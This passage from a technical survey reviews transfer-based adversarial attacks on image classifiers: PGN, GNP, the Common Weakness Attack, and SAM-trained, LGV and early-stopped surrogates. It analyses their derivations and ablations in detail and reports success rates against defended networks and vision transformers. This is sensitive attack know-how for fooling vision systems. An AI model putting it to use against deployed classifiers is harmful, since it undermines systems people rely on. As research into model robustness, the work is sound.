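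With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, STAR fooled Inception-v3 84% of the time, DenseNet-201 91% and VGG-19 97%. AdvST, an earlier style-based attack with similar losses for image quality, fooled the same networks 46%, 48% and 65% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with Qin and colleagues' results, because the images and most of the target networks differ. Besides the inner search, STAR differs from AdvST by adding momentum and random transformations of the input.

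Luo and colleagues present an ablation as proof that seeking flat regions is critical. They report that success falls from 99% to 71% without it, although their table gives 85% for the same test. But the ablation removes the whole adversarial loss, including the term that makes the network misclassify the image. This leaves ordinary style transfer, which apparently fools the classifier most of the time by itself. To measure the effect of flatness, they needed to keep the adversarial loss and remove only the inner search.

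## Gradient norm penalties and SAM over several surrogates, 2023

RAP takes about 3,000 gradient evaluations per image because it searches for the worst neighbour at almost every step. Three attacks published in 2023 look for flat maxima with far less computation. Two penalise the slope of the loss instead of searching, and the third takes a single SAM step on several surrogates together. All three transfer better than MI-FGSM, but the ablations suggest that flatness accounts for only part of the gain.

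### From the worst neighbour to the slope

The linear approximation behind SAM's inner step also leads to a gradient norm penalty. Let $g(x)=\nabla_x J(x,y)$. Within a ball of radius $\rho$, the linearised loss is lowest at $n=-\rho\,g/\|g\|_2$, and therefore

$$\min_{\|n\|_2\le\rho}J(x+n,y)\;\approx\;J(x,y)-\rho\,\|g(x)\|_2$$

An attacker who maximises the right-hand side approximates RAP's objective to first order, using a gradient norm penalty instead of the inner search. RAP limits the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the change, so the same argument gives a penalty on $\|g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

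The approximation loses something near the top of a peak. Take an image with one pixel value, at a distance $z$ from a smooth maximum of height $h$ and curvature $c$, so that $J=h-\tfrac12cz^2$. The lowest loss within $\rho$ is exactly

$$J-\rho\,c|z|-\tfrac12c\rho^2$$

The gradient has size $c|z|$, so the penalty reproduces the middle term and drops the last one. At the maximum, $z=0$, only the last term distinguishes a sharp peak from a flat one. The gradient is zero there however sharp the peak is, so a penalty on the gradient at the adversarial example itself is the same for both.

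This matters less when the perturbation budget stops the attack below the peak, where the slope is not zero. An attacker can also apply the penalty at neighbouring points. If these points are spread evenly within a distance $\zeta$ of the top, the average size of their gradients is $c\zeta/2$, which does grow with the sharpness of the peak.

### Replacing the Hessian with a second gradient

Maximising $J-\lambda\|g\|_2$ requires the gradient of the penalty, which contains the Hessian $H$:

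$$\nabla_x\big(J-\lambda\|g\|_2\big)=g-\lambda\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|_2}$$

For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, $H$ has about 72 billion entries. But the formula needs only the product of $H$ with one direction, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves in that direction. Two gradients a short distance $\alpha$ apart give an estimate:

$$\frac{Hg}{\|g\|_2}\approx\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[g(x)-g\Big(x-\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big)\right]$$

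Substituting this and writing $\delta=\lambda/\alpha$ gives a weighted average of the two gradients:

$$(1-\delta)\,g(x)+\delta\,g\Big(x-\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big)$$

An example with two pixel values shows the effect. Let $J(a,b)=3a+4b+10a^2$, with the current image at $(0,0)$, $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0.5$.

1. The gradient is $(3,4)$, so an ordinary attack raises both values.
2. The point one unit downhill is $(-0.6,-0.8)$, and the gradient there is $(-9,4)$.
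3. The average of the two gradients is $(-3,4)$, so the penalised attack lowers the first value and raises the second.

The loss gets steeper as $a$ increases. The attacker accepts a slightly lower loss to reach a gentler slope.

With $\delta=1$ only the downhill gradient remains, which gives SAM's update with the signs reversed. Then $\lambda=\alpha$, which matches the first-order expansion for a radius of $\alpha$. Smaller values of $\delta$ give a weaker slope penalty than the one derived from the worst-case argument.

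Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, had derived the same formula for network training, where the second point lies uphill because training lowers the loss. They noted that a coefficient of 1 gives exactly SAM, and found that other values did better. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, test error was 18.99% with ordinary training, 16.53% with SAM and 16.02% with a tuned coefficient. Some improvement over SAM is expected, since they first chose the best radius for SAM and then also searched over the coefficient.

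### The PGN attack

Ge and colleagues brought this update to adversarial examples under the name penalising gradient norm (PGN). They started from an assumption: of two adversarial examples made from the same image, the one whose steepest nearby gradient is smaller will tend to transfer better. This leads to the objective

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\Big[J(x^{adv},y)-\lambda\max_{\|x'-x^{adv}\|_\infty\le\zeta}\|\nabla J(x',y)\|_2\Big]$$

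Finding the steepest neighbour would again require a search, so they draw neighbours at random and compute both the loss and the penalty there. Each of the attack's ten steps works as follows:

1. Draw a random neighbour $x'$ by changing every pixel value by up to $\zeta=3\epsilon$, which is 48 on the 0 to 255 scale.
2. Compute the gradient $g'$ at $x'$.
3. Move a short distance $\alpha$ from $x'$ against $g'$ and compute a second gradient $g^*$.
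4. Repeat for 20 neighbours and average $(1-\delta)g'+\delta g^*$ over them, with $\delta=0.5$.
5. Add the average to the running total of MI-FGSM and take a step of 1.6 per pixel in the direction of its sign.

PGN takes 40 gradient evaluations per step, or 400 per image, compared with 10 per image for MI-FGSM. On the same graphics card, a batch of ten images took 30 seconds with PGN and 207 seconds with RAP.

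PGN's sampling radius fits poorly with its theory, which assumes a small neighbourhood. Replacing $J(x^{adv},y)$ with $J(x',y)$ makes sense only if the two points are close. Yet success on ordinary networks peaked at a radius of three times the perturbation budget, and success on adversarially trained networks was still rising there. Success fell on all targets only beyond 4.5 times the budget. In RAP, a large radius allowed the inner search to undo the perturbation. Random noise of the same size is almost perpendicular to the perturbation and leaves most of its effect in place, which may be why PGN tolerates such a wide neighbourhood.

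With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Ge and colleagues obtained these success rates in per cent on unseen networks, the last two of which are vision transformers:

| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarially trained | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 51.0 | 49.0 | 10.9 | 18.9 | 22.2 |
| VMI | 74.8 | 65.5 | 25.0 | 28.4 | 40.8 |
| EMI | 80.7 | 72.4 | 17.0 | 26.0 | 36.7 |
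| RAP | 84.5 | 76.5 | 31.9 | 35.2 | 50.2 |
| PGN | 90.6 | 81.2 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 64.5 |

PGN has the highest rate in every column, and its lead over RAP is larger on the defended network and the transformers than on Inception-v4. The pattern was the same when the attack used three surrogates together (Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2). PGN beat RAP by less than a point on ResNet-101 (94.2% against 93.5%) but by 20 points on the defended network (79.2% against 58.9%). PGN also led on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, for example, PGN succeeded 73.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for RAP and 41.9% for MI.

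Input transformations added little to PGN on Inception-v4, where PGN with diverse inputs reached 93.6% and PGN with translation invariance fell to 87.6%. They helped much more on the defended network, where translation invariance raised PGN's success rate from 45.3% to 65.5%, and diverse inputs, scale invariance and Admix each raised it to about 60%.

The PGN paper plots the surrogate's loss along two random directions around a few adversarial images as evidence of flatness. The surfaces around PGN's images look wider and smoother. Like RAP's plots, these show little about the worst nearby loss because the directions are random. Three of the five images in the larger set of plots were also chosen because PGN's version transferred and the other attacks' versions did not.

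### How much the penalty adds

To test the penalty without the averaging over 20 neighbours, Ge and colleagues added it to I-FGSM in two ways, once with exact second derivatives and once with the finite difference:

| Penalty | Inception-v4 (%) | Inception-ResNet-v2 (%) | ResNet-101 (%) | Time for 1,000 images (s) | Memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 19.1 | 38.1 | 52 | 1,631 |
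| Exact second derivatives | 39.2 | 30.2 | 47.0 | 470 | 7,887 |
| Finite difference | 37.9 | 28.6 | 45.7 | 96 | 1,631 |

The finite difference gives nearly all the improvement of the exact method in a fifth of the time. The perturbations from the two methods had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. The paper describes the exact method as taking time proportional to the square of the image size, but its timings show a factor of nine, because software does not have to form the whole Hessian.

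The objective in this test still uses a random neighbour at each step, so the ten-point gain on Inception-v4 may not come from the penalty alone. Another experiment removed the random sampling altogether and replaced the gradient in six existing attacks with the average of the two neighbouring gradients. The surrogate was again Inception-v3:

| Attack | Inception-v4: alone | with penalty | Defended Inception-ResNet-v2: alone | with penalty |
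|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 28.1 | 33.1 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| MI | 50.8 | 56.4 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| NI | 62.3 | 68.6 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| VMI | 75.2 | 79.8 | 24.8 | 27.8 |
| EMI | 81.6 | 83.6 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| RAP | 84.6 | 90.3 | 32.7 | 39.3 |

The penalty helped every attack on Inception-v4, by 2 to 6 points. I-FGSM gained 5 points, half its gain in the earlier test, which suggests that the single random neighbour supplied the other half. The penalty made little difference on the defended network except when added to VMI or RAP. Full PGN beat MI by 40 points on Inception-v4 and by 34 on the defended network, so most of its lead must come from the random neighbours or from their interaction with the penalty.

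A test of the step $\alpha$ in the finite difference supports the same conclusion. On Inception-v4, PGN succeeded 91.6% of the time with $\alpha$ at its normal value of 0.0063 (on images scaled from 0 to 1), 86.4% at 0.0001 and 85.3% at 0.00001. Ge and colleagues explain that the two gradients become identical as the step shrinks, so the method reduces to MI-FGSM. The reduced method still averages gradients over random neighbours, however, and it did far better than plain MI-FGSM, which succeeded 51.0% of the time. Because they kept $\delta$ fixed, the penalty coefficient $\lambda=\delta\alpha$ shrank too, so the test cannot show whether a more accurate finite difference would help.

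The distance between the two points is also somewhat uncertain. The derivation divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, but the printed algorithm divides it by the sum of its components' absolute values. With 268,000 pixel values, the second choice makes the step so small that the gradient should barely change. Since the size of $\alpha$ clearly affected the results, the experiments probably used some other scaling.

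### GNP: the same penalty with an uphill step

Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *GNP Attack*, published the same penalty independently of random sampling. They estimate the Hessian product from a point uphill, which gives

$$(1+\beta)\,g(x)-\beta\,g\Big(x+r\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big),\qquad \beta=\frac{\lambda}{r}$$

In the two-pixel example with $r=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the gradient at the uphill point is $(15,4)$ and the combination is again $(-3,4)$. The two formulas give the same result for any quadratic loss if the penalty coefficient is the same. They differ when the curvature changes between the downhill and uphill points.

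Wu, Luo and Wunsch used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ran every attack for 100 steps on 5,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly. They set $\beta$ to 0.8 and $r$ to 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At the usual budget of 16, the penalty raised average success on ten targets from 62.8% to 79.0% for MI-FGSM and from 87.5% to 92.0% for diverse inputs. I-FGSM gained most at a budget of 8, where its average success rose from 27.5% to 54.0%. When they combined diverse inputs with translation invariance, the penalty raised success on a defended Inception-ResNet-v2 from 39.0% to 52.9%.

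These gains are much larger than the 2 to 6 points that the penalty added without sampling in the PGN paper, although both methods compute one extra gradient per step. The experiments differ in surrogate, targets, images and number of steps, and neither paper tests which of these differences explains the gap.

The GNP settings also correspond to a very small neighbourhood. The penalty coefficient is $\lambda=\beta r=0.008$, so to first order the attack maximises the lowest loss within a radius of 0.008. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, a perturbation that changes every value by the full budget of 16 has a length of about 24, roughly 3,000 times that radius. RAP's best radius was about as large as the budget. The two attacks seek flatness on such different scales that the success of one is little evidence that the other will work. In the GNP ablation, the success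 rate depended only weakly on $r$ and stayed about level for $\beta$ between 0.6 and 1.6, well above the rate with no penalty.

The older Nesterov attack (NI) raises a further difficulty. It steps ahead along its accumulated direction before taking the gradient, which is close to using the gradient at an uphill point. That gradient is approximately $g+rHg/\|g\|_2$, which is the gradient of $J+r\|g\|_2$, so using it alone favours steeper places, the opposite of what GNP does. Yet NI transfers better than MI to Inception-v4. The comparison is only approximate because the accumulated direction is not exactly the gradient, but it shows that an attack can improve by taking its gradient at a nearby point even when that point was not chosen to make the loss flatter.

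### Several surrogates and their separate maxima

PGN and GNP describe the surface of a surrogate and rely on the target's surface being similar. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, began with the targets. For each possible target $i$, let $J_i$ be its loss, $p_i$ the local maximum of $J_i$ closest to the adversarial example $x$, and $H_i$ the Hessian there. The gradient is zero at $p_i$, so expanding the loss to second order gives

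$$J_i(x)\approx J_i(p_i)-\tfrac12\,(x-p_i)^\top(-H_i)(x-p_i)$$

The subtracted term is the loss that the attacker misses by being at $x$ instead of at the target's own peak. At a peak the curvature is negative, so $-H_i$ makes the term positive. To limit its average over targets, Chen and colleagues derived the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top(-H_i)(x-p_i)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big]$$

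Here $\|H_i\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The attacker should therefore look for a point where the targets' losses are flat and each target's own peak is nearby. The paper calls such a point a common weakness, and its method for finding one the Common Weakness Attack (CWA).

For a single target, the corresponding inequality always holds. With several targets, splitting the average of a product into a product of averages also requires assuming that curvature and squared distance have zero covariance. If half the targets have curvature 1 and a peak at squared distance 1, and the other half have curvature 9 and a peak at squared distance 9, the average product is 41 but the product of the averages is 25, so the bound fails. If the sharper peaks are instead the nearer ones, the average product is 9, well below 25, and the bound holds.

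Chen and colleagues argue that curvature describes the shape of the surface and distance describes its sideways shift, so the two should be independent. But $p_i$ is by definition the closest peak, and a rough surface with many sharp peaks will probably have one nearby. The covariance between curvature and distance may therefore be negative. If so, the bound would still hold, but reducing one of its two factors might not reduce the missed loss, because the other could rise.

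The expansion has two other weak points. It treats the height of the peaks, $J_i(p_i)$, as roughly constant, based on theorems about networks' training losses as functions of their weights. Those theorems do not cover a trained network's loss as a function of its input pixels. The expansion also assumes that the gradient is zero at the peak, but within a fixed budget the highest loss often lies on the boundary, where the gradient need not be zero.

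The attacker cannot measure the peaks of unseen targets, so the paper links them statistically to the surrogates' peaks. It assumes that the targets' peaks follow a Gaussian distribution around a common centre and treats the surrogates as a sample. Under this assumption, if one adversarial example's surrogate peaks are much more spread out than another's, its target peaks probably are too. With six surrogates, one spread must be about five times the other for the paper's test to reach the usual 5% error rate.

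### The SAM step

To reduce the curvature, Chen and colleagues adapted SAM to a limit on each pixel. With $J$ now standing for the loss on the surrogates' averaged logits, each iteration steps down the loss by $r$ per pixel and then up by $\alpha$:

$$x^r=\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x_t-r\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x_t))\},\qquad x^f=\mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\{x^r+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x^r))\}$$

The attack adds the net movement $x^f-x_t$ to a running total, as MI-FGSM does with gradients, and moves the image by that total. This version, called MI-SAM, uses two gradient evaluations per surrogate at each iteration.

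With a budget of 16, $r$ is about 1.1 and $\alpha$ is 3.2. A pixel's net movement is 2.1 if its gradient has the same sign at both points, and 4.3 if the sign changes, because the two steps then point the same way. MI-SAM therefore moves pixels about twice as far when their gradient reverses a short distance downhill.

Standard SAM would ignore the first sign when updating the image. In PGN's notation, the combined step resembles $\delta=1.5$ with signs in place of gradients, while SAM uses $\delta=1$ and PGN uses 0.5. The values differ because Chen and colleagues maximise the worst nearby loss minus the loss at $x$, which rewards flatness alone. They report that this worked better than including the loss.

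This attack uses one downhill step for all surrogates, although SAM in training works best when small groups of examples have separate perturbations. The step is shared partly because this is easier to run in parallel and partly because averaging the logits gave better results.

### The cosine similarity step

The second part of the attack tries to bring $x$ close to every surrogate's peak. If surrogate $i$ has a quadratic loss with gradient $g_i$ at $x$, then $x-p_i=H_i^{-1}g_i$, so the distance is at most proportional to the size of the gradient. Let $M$ be the largest value of $\|H_i^{-1}\|_F^2$ among the $n$ surrogates. At a maximum of their combined loss, the gradients add up to zero, and expanding the square of that sum leads to

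$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x-p_i\|_2^2\;\le\;-\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{j<i}g_i^\top g_j$$

A larger dot product between the surrogates' gradients makes the bound smaller, so Chen and colleagues try to make the gradients agree. They use cosine similarity instead of the dot product because it ignores length, and gradients of very different lengths would interfere with the SAM step.

This change breaks the link with the bound. When two gradients add up to zero, they point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1 however short they are. The bound can shrink only if the gradients get shorter. Aligning them makes sense earlier in the attack, when their sum is not zero, but the theorem does not cover that stage.

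The two aims can also conflict. In one dimension, if the slope at $x$ has size $s$ and the peak has curvature $c$, the peak is a distance $s/c$ away and the missed loss is $s^2/(2c)$. A flatter peak reduces the missed loss when the distance is fixed, but increases it when the slope is fixed, because the peak is then further away.

The algorithm, called the cosine similarity encourager (CSE), needs no second derivatives. Starting from the current image, it takes a small step for each surrogate in turn. To take each step, it computes that surrogate's gradient where the previous step ended, scales the gradient to a fixed length and moves along it with step size $\beta$. After the last surrogate, it uses the total movement as the direction for one larger step from the starting image.

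Stepping along each surrogate's gradient in turn tends to align their gradients, because each step changes the next gradient. A step along $g_1$ changes the second surrogate's gradient by about $\beta H_2g_1/\|g_1\|_2$. In the reverse order, the first surrogate's gradient changes by about $\beta H_1g_2/\|g_2\|_2$. Apart from the scaling, these terms sum to the gradient of $g_1^\top g_2$, so averaged over random orders, the update raises the dot product as well as the two losses. The full attack, MI-CWA, takes SAM's downhill step first and then steps along each surrogate's gradient in turn.

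### What SAM and gradient alignment each add

Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately on 1,000 images with the usual budget and ten iterations. Their six surrogates were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks, one of them a small XCiT, a type of vision transformer. These are the success rates in per cent on seven of their 31 targets:

| Target | MI | MI-SAM | MI-CSE | MI-CWA |
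|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 84.6 | 89.2 | 97.3 | 97.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network | 81.6 | 90.1 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.2 | 68.9 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Swin-S | 66.0 | 75.1 | 88.6 | 87.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 42.5 | 47.9 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 37.4 | 43.9 | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| XCiT-L12, adversarially trained | 19.8 | 26.9 | 71.0 | 71.7 |

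The SAM step alone improved MI on every target in the table. The average success rate rose from 82.1% to 88.2% on 16 ordinary targets and from 37.2% to 43.4% on eight adversarially trained ones. CSE without the SAM step brought the averages to 96.1% and 74.7%. Adding the SAM step to CSE changed these averages by only 0.05 and 0.4 points and doubled the number of gradient evaluations. Success was higher on 14 of the 24 targets, lower on eight and unchanged on two. With these surrogates, nearly all of MI-CWA's success comes from CSE, which does not seek flatness.

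The result depends heavily on the surrogates. In a second test, Chen and colleagues used only four ordinary ResNets:

| Target | MI | MI-SAM | MI-CSE | MI-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 81.6 | 88.1 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 77.6 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.9 | 61.9 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
| Swin-S | 60.3 | 70.8 | 59.5 | 58.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 38.6 | 39.9 | 38.0 | 38.2 |
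| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 34.1 | 36.1 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| XCiT-L12, adversarially trained | 16.3 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 18.2 |

CSE no longer has a large advantage on defended targets, and it does worse than plain MI on the two transformers. The SAM step still adds 9 to 12 points on the transformers and ConvNeXt-T, but only one or two on the defended networks. With a third set of surrogates (three Inception-type networks and a ResNet-152), SAM again beat CSE on ViT-B/16, by 60.3% to 53.4%.

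Chen and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in their main test. CSE helps most when some surrogate resembles the target, while SAM helps either way. They suggest that when the logits are averaged, the other surrogates outweigh the most useful one. CSE gives every surrogate a step of the same length, so each of the two adversarially trained surrogates counts as much as each of the four ResNets. This equal weighting could explain much of the gain on defended targets without any gradient alignment.

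Measurements of the gradients fit that explanation. The average cosine similarity rose only from 0.185 with MI to 0.193 with MI-CWA between surrogates, and from 0.024 to 0.032 between surrogates and targets, while success on the defended networks nearly doubled. However, success also rose with the inner step size $\beta$ up to a point, and a larger $\beta$ strengthens the alignment without changing the relative weight of the surrogates. Separating the two effects would require comparing CSE with an attack that averages equally scaled gradients computed at the same point.

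Two further ablations show when adding the SAM step makes CSE less successful. At a budget of 4, it lowered success on all 16 ordinary targets, for instance from 41.9% to 35.8% on ConvNeXt-T. The downhill step may have been too large, since it kept its original size and was now about a quarter of the budget.

With the usual budget but no momentum, adding SAM to CSE again lowered success on all 16 ordinary targets, but it raised success on all eight adversarially trained ones. Success fell from 83.0% to 72.5% on ConvNeXt-T and rose from 67.1% to 72.0% on XCiT-L12. Without CSE, the SAM step helped more when there was no momentum. It raised success on ViT-B/16 from 35.0% to 55.8% without momentum, and from 59.2% to 68.9% with it. Momentum and SAM therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit, even though momentum does not explicitly search for a flat maximum.

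## Training the surrogate with SAM, 2022 to 2025

The attacks described so far leave the surrogate unchanged and alter how the attacker perturbs the pixels. An attacker can also retrain the surrogate with SAM, using it for its original purpose of flattening the loss over the weights, and then run an ordinary attack. On ImageNet, this has more than doubled the average success rate of I-FGSM. But a loss that is flat over the weights is not necessarily flat over the pixels. SAM-trained surrogates also have gradients more similar to those of other networks, which may explain part of the gain.

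### Collecting weights near a minimum

In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) first added random noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-50. Attacks crafted on these noisy copies fooled another ResNet-50 in 60.6% of cases, compared with 45.3% for attacks crafted on the original. The weight noise helped only within a narrow range of sizes, and adding noise to the pixel gradients did not help.

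LGV, short for "large geometric vicinity", replaces the noise with weights that training itself passes through. The attacker resumes training a finished network for five to ten epochs at a constant learning rate, high enough to leave the original minimum, and saves the weights four times per epoch. Each step of the attack then uses one of the saved networks, so the attack needs no more gradient evaluations per image than before. These are the success rates in per cent for I-FGSM with ResNet-50 surrogates:

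| Surrogate | Another ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.3 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Original with noise on the weights | 60.6 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 6.6 |
| Average of the saved weights | 84.9 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| Average with noise on the weights | 90.2 | 49.9 | 47.4 | 13.5 |
| All the saved networks | 95.4 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 25.3 |

Averaging the saved weights gives a single network whose loss is much flatter in weight space than the original's. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian over the weights was 30, compared with 558 for the original. Gubri and colleagues argue that this improves transfer because an adversarial example on a wide peak of the surrogate's loss can still have high loss on the target when the target's peak is shifted. They plotted the loss on a plane through each clean image and two adversarial versions of it, one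 from the original network and one from LGV, and averaged over 500 images. The original network's examples sat on sharp peaks, while LGV's sat in a wide region of high loss. The loss of a separately trained ResNet-50 had much the same shape as LGV's but was shifted.

Transfer depends on the differences between the saved weights as well as on flatness. Each saved network is also flatter than the original, with an average largest eigenvalue of 168, but a single one is not enough for good transfer. When Gubri and colleagues added the differences to the averaged weights from another training run, the resulting surrogates beat surrogates made with random noise by 8.6 points on average. Some directions in weight space therefore help more than others, even across separately trained networks.

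### Why early-stopped networks make better surrogates

Perturbations also transfer better if the attacker stops training the surrogate early. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained ResNet-50 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and attacked them after every epoch. The attacks' success on other networks peaked one to two thirds of the way through training and then fell, except on two vision transformers, where it levelled off. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's accuracy was still rising as transfer declined.

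Surrogates trained on versions of CIFAR-10 that contain mostly robust features, patterns that small perturbations cannot reverse, transferred best between about epochs 50 and 100 and then got worse. Surrogates trained on versions with mostly fragile features did the same. This conflicts with the usual explanation for the decline, that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later. Under that explanation, a surrogate trained on fragile features should improve with more training. A surrogate trained on ordinary images also reached its best epoch at the same time against targets trained on either kind of feature.

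The timing of the peak in transfer depended on the learning rate. The standard CIFAR-10 schedule divides the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100, and transfer peaked between epochs 51 and 55. When the researchers moved the drop, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak. Sharpness over the weights fell abruptly at each drop, then slowly rose again while transfer declined. Sharpness could therefore explain the peak, but lowering the learning rate also changes other things, such as the training loss, so the researchers next reduced sharpness directly.

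### Seven sharpness-aware optimisers

One of the seven methods, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), averages the weights from the last quarter of training. The others were SAM and five variants:

- ASAM, the adaptive version.
- GSAM, which uses only part of the gradient from SAM's inner step.
- AGSAM, which combines those two.
- WASAM, which combines SAM with weight averaging.
- LookSAM, which saves time by computing SAM's extra gradient only at every fifth step.

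All seven produced better surrogates than ordinary training run to completion. For a ResNet-18 surrogate, SAM with the default radius of 0.05 raised the average success rate on ten ImageNet targets from 13.3% to 18.7%. Stopping ordinary training at its best epoch gave 14.5%.

Much larger gains came from a larger radius. Gubri and colleagues tuned $\rho$ on a separate set of targets and chose an unusually large value for SAM, reported as 0.3 in the main text and 0.4 in the appendix. The next table shows average success on ten targets for ResNet-50 surrogates, at a perturbation budget of 4 instead of the usual 16. Training compute is relative to full ordinary training on ImageNet.

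| Surrogate training | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full | 17.8 | 56.1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0 | 70.2 | 0.77 |
| SWA | 20.8 | 60.3 | 1 |
| Adversarial, with very small perturbations | 49.7 | 62.5 | 4 |
| LookSAM, large $\rho$ | 34.9 | 77.5 | 1.23 |
| SAM, large $\rho$ | 48.8 | 85.5 | 2 |
| AGSAM, large $\rho$ | 53.1 | 85.7 | 2 |

SAM beat early stopping by 28.8 points on ImageNet and 15.3 on CIFAR-10. However, the large radius made the surrogate less accurate. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 69.8% accuracy with ordinary training, 70.3% with SAM at the default radius and 67.9% with SAM at the large radius. So the surrogates that transferred best did not generalise best to new images. Stronger regularisation does not always improve transfer. ResNet-50 surrogates transferred best with the same weight decay as the targets, and adding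 more made them transfer less well.

These averages combine very different results for different targets. On ImageNet, SAM with a large radius raised success on another ResNet-50 from 44.5% to 85.7%, but success on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 rose only from 1.8% to 4.0%. Slight adversarial training reached 17.4% on the transformer and 40.8% on Inception-v3, where SAM reached 20.5%. A small sideways shift more plausibly describes the difference between two ResNets than the difference between a ResNet and a transformer.

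RAP added about 8 points to I-FGSM on the ordinary ImageNet surrogate and 7 on the SAM-trained one, where it reached 56.2%. RAP and SAM training therefore do not simply duplicate each other. But momentum, which does not search for flatness, added more than RAP on both surrogates and reached 59.6% on the SAM-trained one. LGV gained little from starting with a SAM-trained network, rising from 53.5% to 54.7%.

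### Smoothness and gradient similarity

The success of slight adversarial training raises a puzzle, because surrogates trained against larger perturbations transfer worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain this through two properties. One is the model's smoothness over the pixels, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input, averaged over images:

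$$\sigma=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2J(x,y)\big)\big]$$

A lower $\sigma$ means a smoother model. The other property is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the pixel gradients of the surrogate, $J_s$, and the target, $J_t$:

$$S=\frac{\nabla_xJ_s\cdot\nabla_xJ_t}{\|\nabla_xJ_s\|_2\,\|\nabla_xJ_t\|_2}$$

Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on transfer that rises as the surrogate's loss becomes less curved and as its gradients become more similar to the target network's. Adversarial training reduces curvature but also makes the gradients less similar. Near a minimum of the loss over the pixels, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\epsilon^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction, so training against such perturbations penalises curvature. In their measurements, curvature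 fell steeply as $\epsilon$ grew from zero and then levelled off, while gradient similarity kept declining. As $\epsilon$ grows, success on other networks therefore first rises and then falls.

They attribute the loss of similarity to training on images unlike those the target learned from. To test this, they trained surrogates on data altered in four common ways. Label smoothing, which moves some of the probability from the correct label to the others, made surrogates smoother but less similar to the targets. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, it reduced the attack success rate on VGG-16 from 71.4% to 44.8%. A surrogate that is smooth with respect to the pixels can therefore still transfer poorly if its gradients point in different directions from the target's.

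Zhang and colleagues then tried methods that smooth the surrogate without changing the data. They penalised either the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels or the gradients of the logits, and combined each penalty with SAM. The surrogates were a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNette:

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10: DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10: VGG-16 | ImageNette: DenseNet-121 | ImageNette: VGG-16 |
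|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.7 | 42.3 | 42.7 | 28.7 |
| Adversarial | 65.3 | 50.3 | 68.7 | 52.1 |
| Loss gradient penalty | 63.7 | 55.6 | 85.6 | 62.5 |
| Logit gradient penalty | 84.1 | 65.8 | 87.0 | 68.5 |
| SAM | 88.5 | 64.3 | 72.8 | 58.7 |
| SAM and loss gradient penalty | 65.4 | 58.2 | 92.6 | 72.5 |
| SAM and logit gradient penalty | 91.5 | 70.1 | 93.6 | 76.6 |

SAM with the logit penalty has the highest rate in every column. SAM with the loss penalty does well on ImageNette but falls below ordinary training on DenseNet-121 at the small CIFAR-10 budget.

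Both penalties gave smoother surrogates than SAM, yet SAM beat them in most of the CIFAR-10 tests. Gradient similarity may explain this. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 was 0.141. SAM raised it by 0.055, the logit penalty by 0.044, and the two together by 0.078, while the loss penalty lowered it by 0.002. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a SAM-trained network may act like an average of many networks, though they call this speculative.

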